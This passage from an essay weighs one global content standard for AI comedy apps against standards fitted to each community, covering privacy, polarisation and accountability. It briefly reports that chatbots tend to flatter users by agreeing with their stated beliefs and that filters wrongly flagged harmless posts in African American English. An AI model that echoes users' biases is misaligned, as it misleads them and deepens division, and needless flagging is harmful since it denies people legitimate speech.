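Some of the most useful facts about an audience are sensitive. Leibo and colleagues warn that a model using them may learn to discriminate, and that the system may expose private information. They recommend Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, under which privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit its setting. For example, a comic who tells a writing app that he is gay, to get help with a routine, has not agreed to let the app share that with advertisers.

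They also hope that a large market of specialised apps would make such data unnecessary, because a user's choice of app would give the model most of the information it needs. But that choice can itself reveal something private. An app for gay Muslim comedians would hold a list of users that could endanger them, even if it never asked them a question.

Asking the user "Who will hear this?" is often better than guessing who the user is. The answer is more useful to the model, and the user can decide how much to reveal. Users may lie, but a guess can also be wrong.

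Current models may not be very good at asking. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement among stakeholders or missing information. Only 13.7% of the replies dealt with the difficulty properly, and 27.2% did so at least partly. The researchers wrote the prompts to expose this weakness, so models should do better on ordinary requests.

### When fitting becomes flattery

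A model that adapts to a group may tell its members whatever they like to hear. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots tend to agree with users' stated beliefs, and that people and biased AI systems can reinforce each other's biases. Peter and Devlin cite a 2024 paper on the bounds of personalisation, in which Hannah Kirk and others warned about echo chambers and about reducing communities to oversimplified versions of themselves. A comedy app might do both, feeding a club's contempt for outsiders and giving the club's own comics a caricature of their culture.

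Leibo and colleagues argue, somewhat reassuringly, that a biased social media feed seems to show people what their friends think, whereas they learn nothing about their friends from talking to a chatbot. But this is less true of a chatbot that the friends have trained. If the club's bot joins in when someone sneers at immigrants, a regular could reasonably conclude that the other regulars would too.

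Lecturing people may not reduce polarisation. Leibo and colleagues describe several experiments in which showing social media users opposing views either had no effect on polarisation or made it worse. They knew of no evidence that neutral chatbots reduce it.

A more promising limit is to fit a model's manner to the group but not its claims about the world. The model can swear like the group's regulars without agreeing with them about immigrants. This is hard to do in comedy, where the premise of a joke may be a stereotype, but the limit would stop a model from affirming the stereotype after the joke. Developers could also let a system learn a new norm but not act on it until the norm has passed safety tests, as Leibo and colleagues suggest. The delay would give someone time to notice a club's humour turning nasty.

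The right limits depend on what the product is for. Peter and Devlin say that game characters should differ from one another, but that chatbots advising voters should present a range of party positions to everyone. They argue that citizens could become more polarised if each party ran its own voting adviser. A comedy app is more like a game, but it becomes more like a voting adviser the more it comments on real people and events.

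### The best case for one global standard

A defender of a single standard can accept that tastes differ and still argue that people are better off sharing a rule.

One advantage of a company publishing a single standard is that comedians know what to expect and researchers know what to test. If the standard varied across fifty communities and four settings, researchers might have to test 200 combinations. Peter and Devlin value consistency in voting advice enough to accept a training method that narrows the range of a model's answers. Consistency matters less for jokes, and a varying standard can also be predictable if the rule for varying it is simple, such as allowing swearing only in apps for adults.

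Equal treatment is a more serious concern. A model could answer one person's request with a joke and refuse the same request from another because it classified only the first as a member of the group. That is insulting, especially if the classification is wrong. But a uniform rule can also burden some people more than others, as filters did when they flagged harmless posts in African American English.

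The objection applies more to fitting standards to a user's identity than to fitting them to a setting. Most people accept that a club and a school have different rules, but far fewer would accept a club whose rules depended on each guest's ethnicity. Developers could therefore vary standards freely between settings and be much more cautious about varying them between users. However, a speaker's identity sometimes changes what a joke means, so the stand-up may lose some help that a better-informed model could safely give.

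Accountability may be the strongest argument for a single standard, because everybody knows whom to blame when one company sets it. When a model is adapted in layers, the provider can blame the community's training, the community can blame the base model, and both can blame a few users whose feedback shifted the model. Leibo and colleagues give each layer duties, but they don't settle who answers for harm the layers cause together. Before separate standards spread, somebody would have to keep a record of who changed what, and people outside the community would need somewhere to complain.

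A cautious common standard can also protect people whom no community represents. In the example with three groups, the middle standard gives C a 6 without relying on A's restraint, but A loses 3 points. Whether that loss is fair depends on how often jokes reach the people they hurt and how badly they hurt them, and the rating studies and audits measured neither.

This defence works best for a well-chosen middle standard. A company that mainly fears complaints may choose the strict one instead, which in the example is worse for both the average user and the worst-off group.
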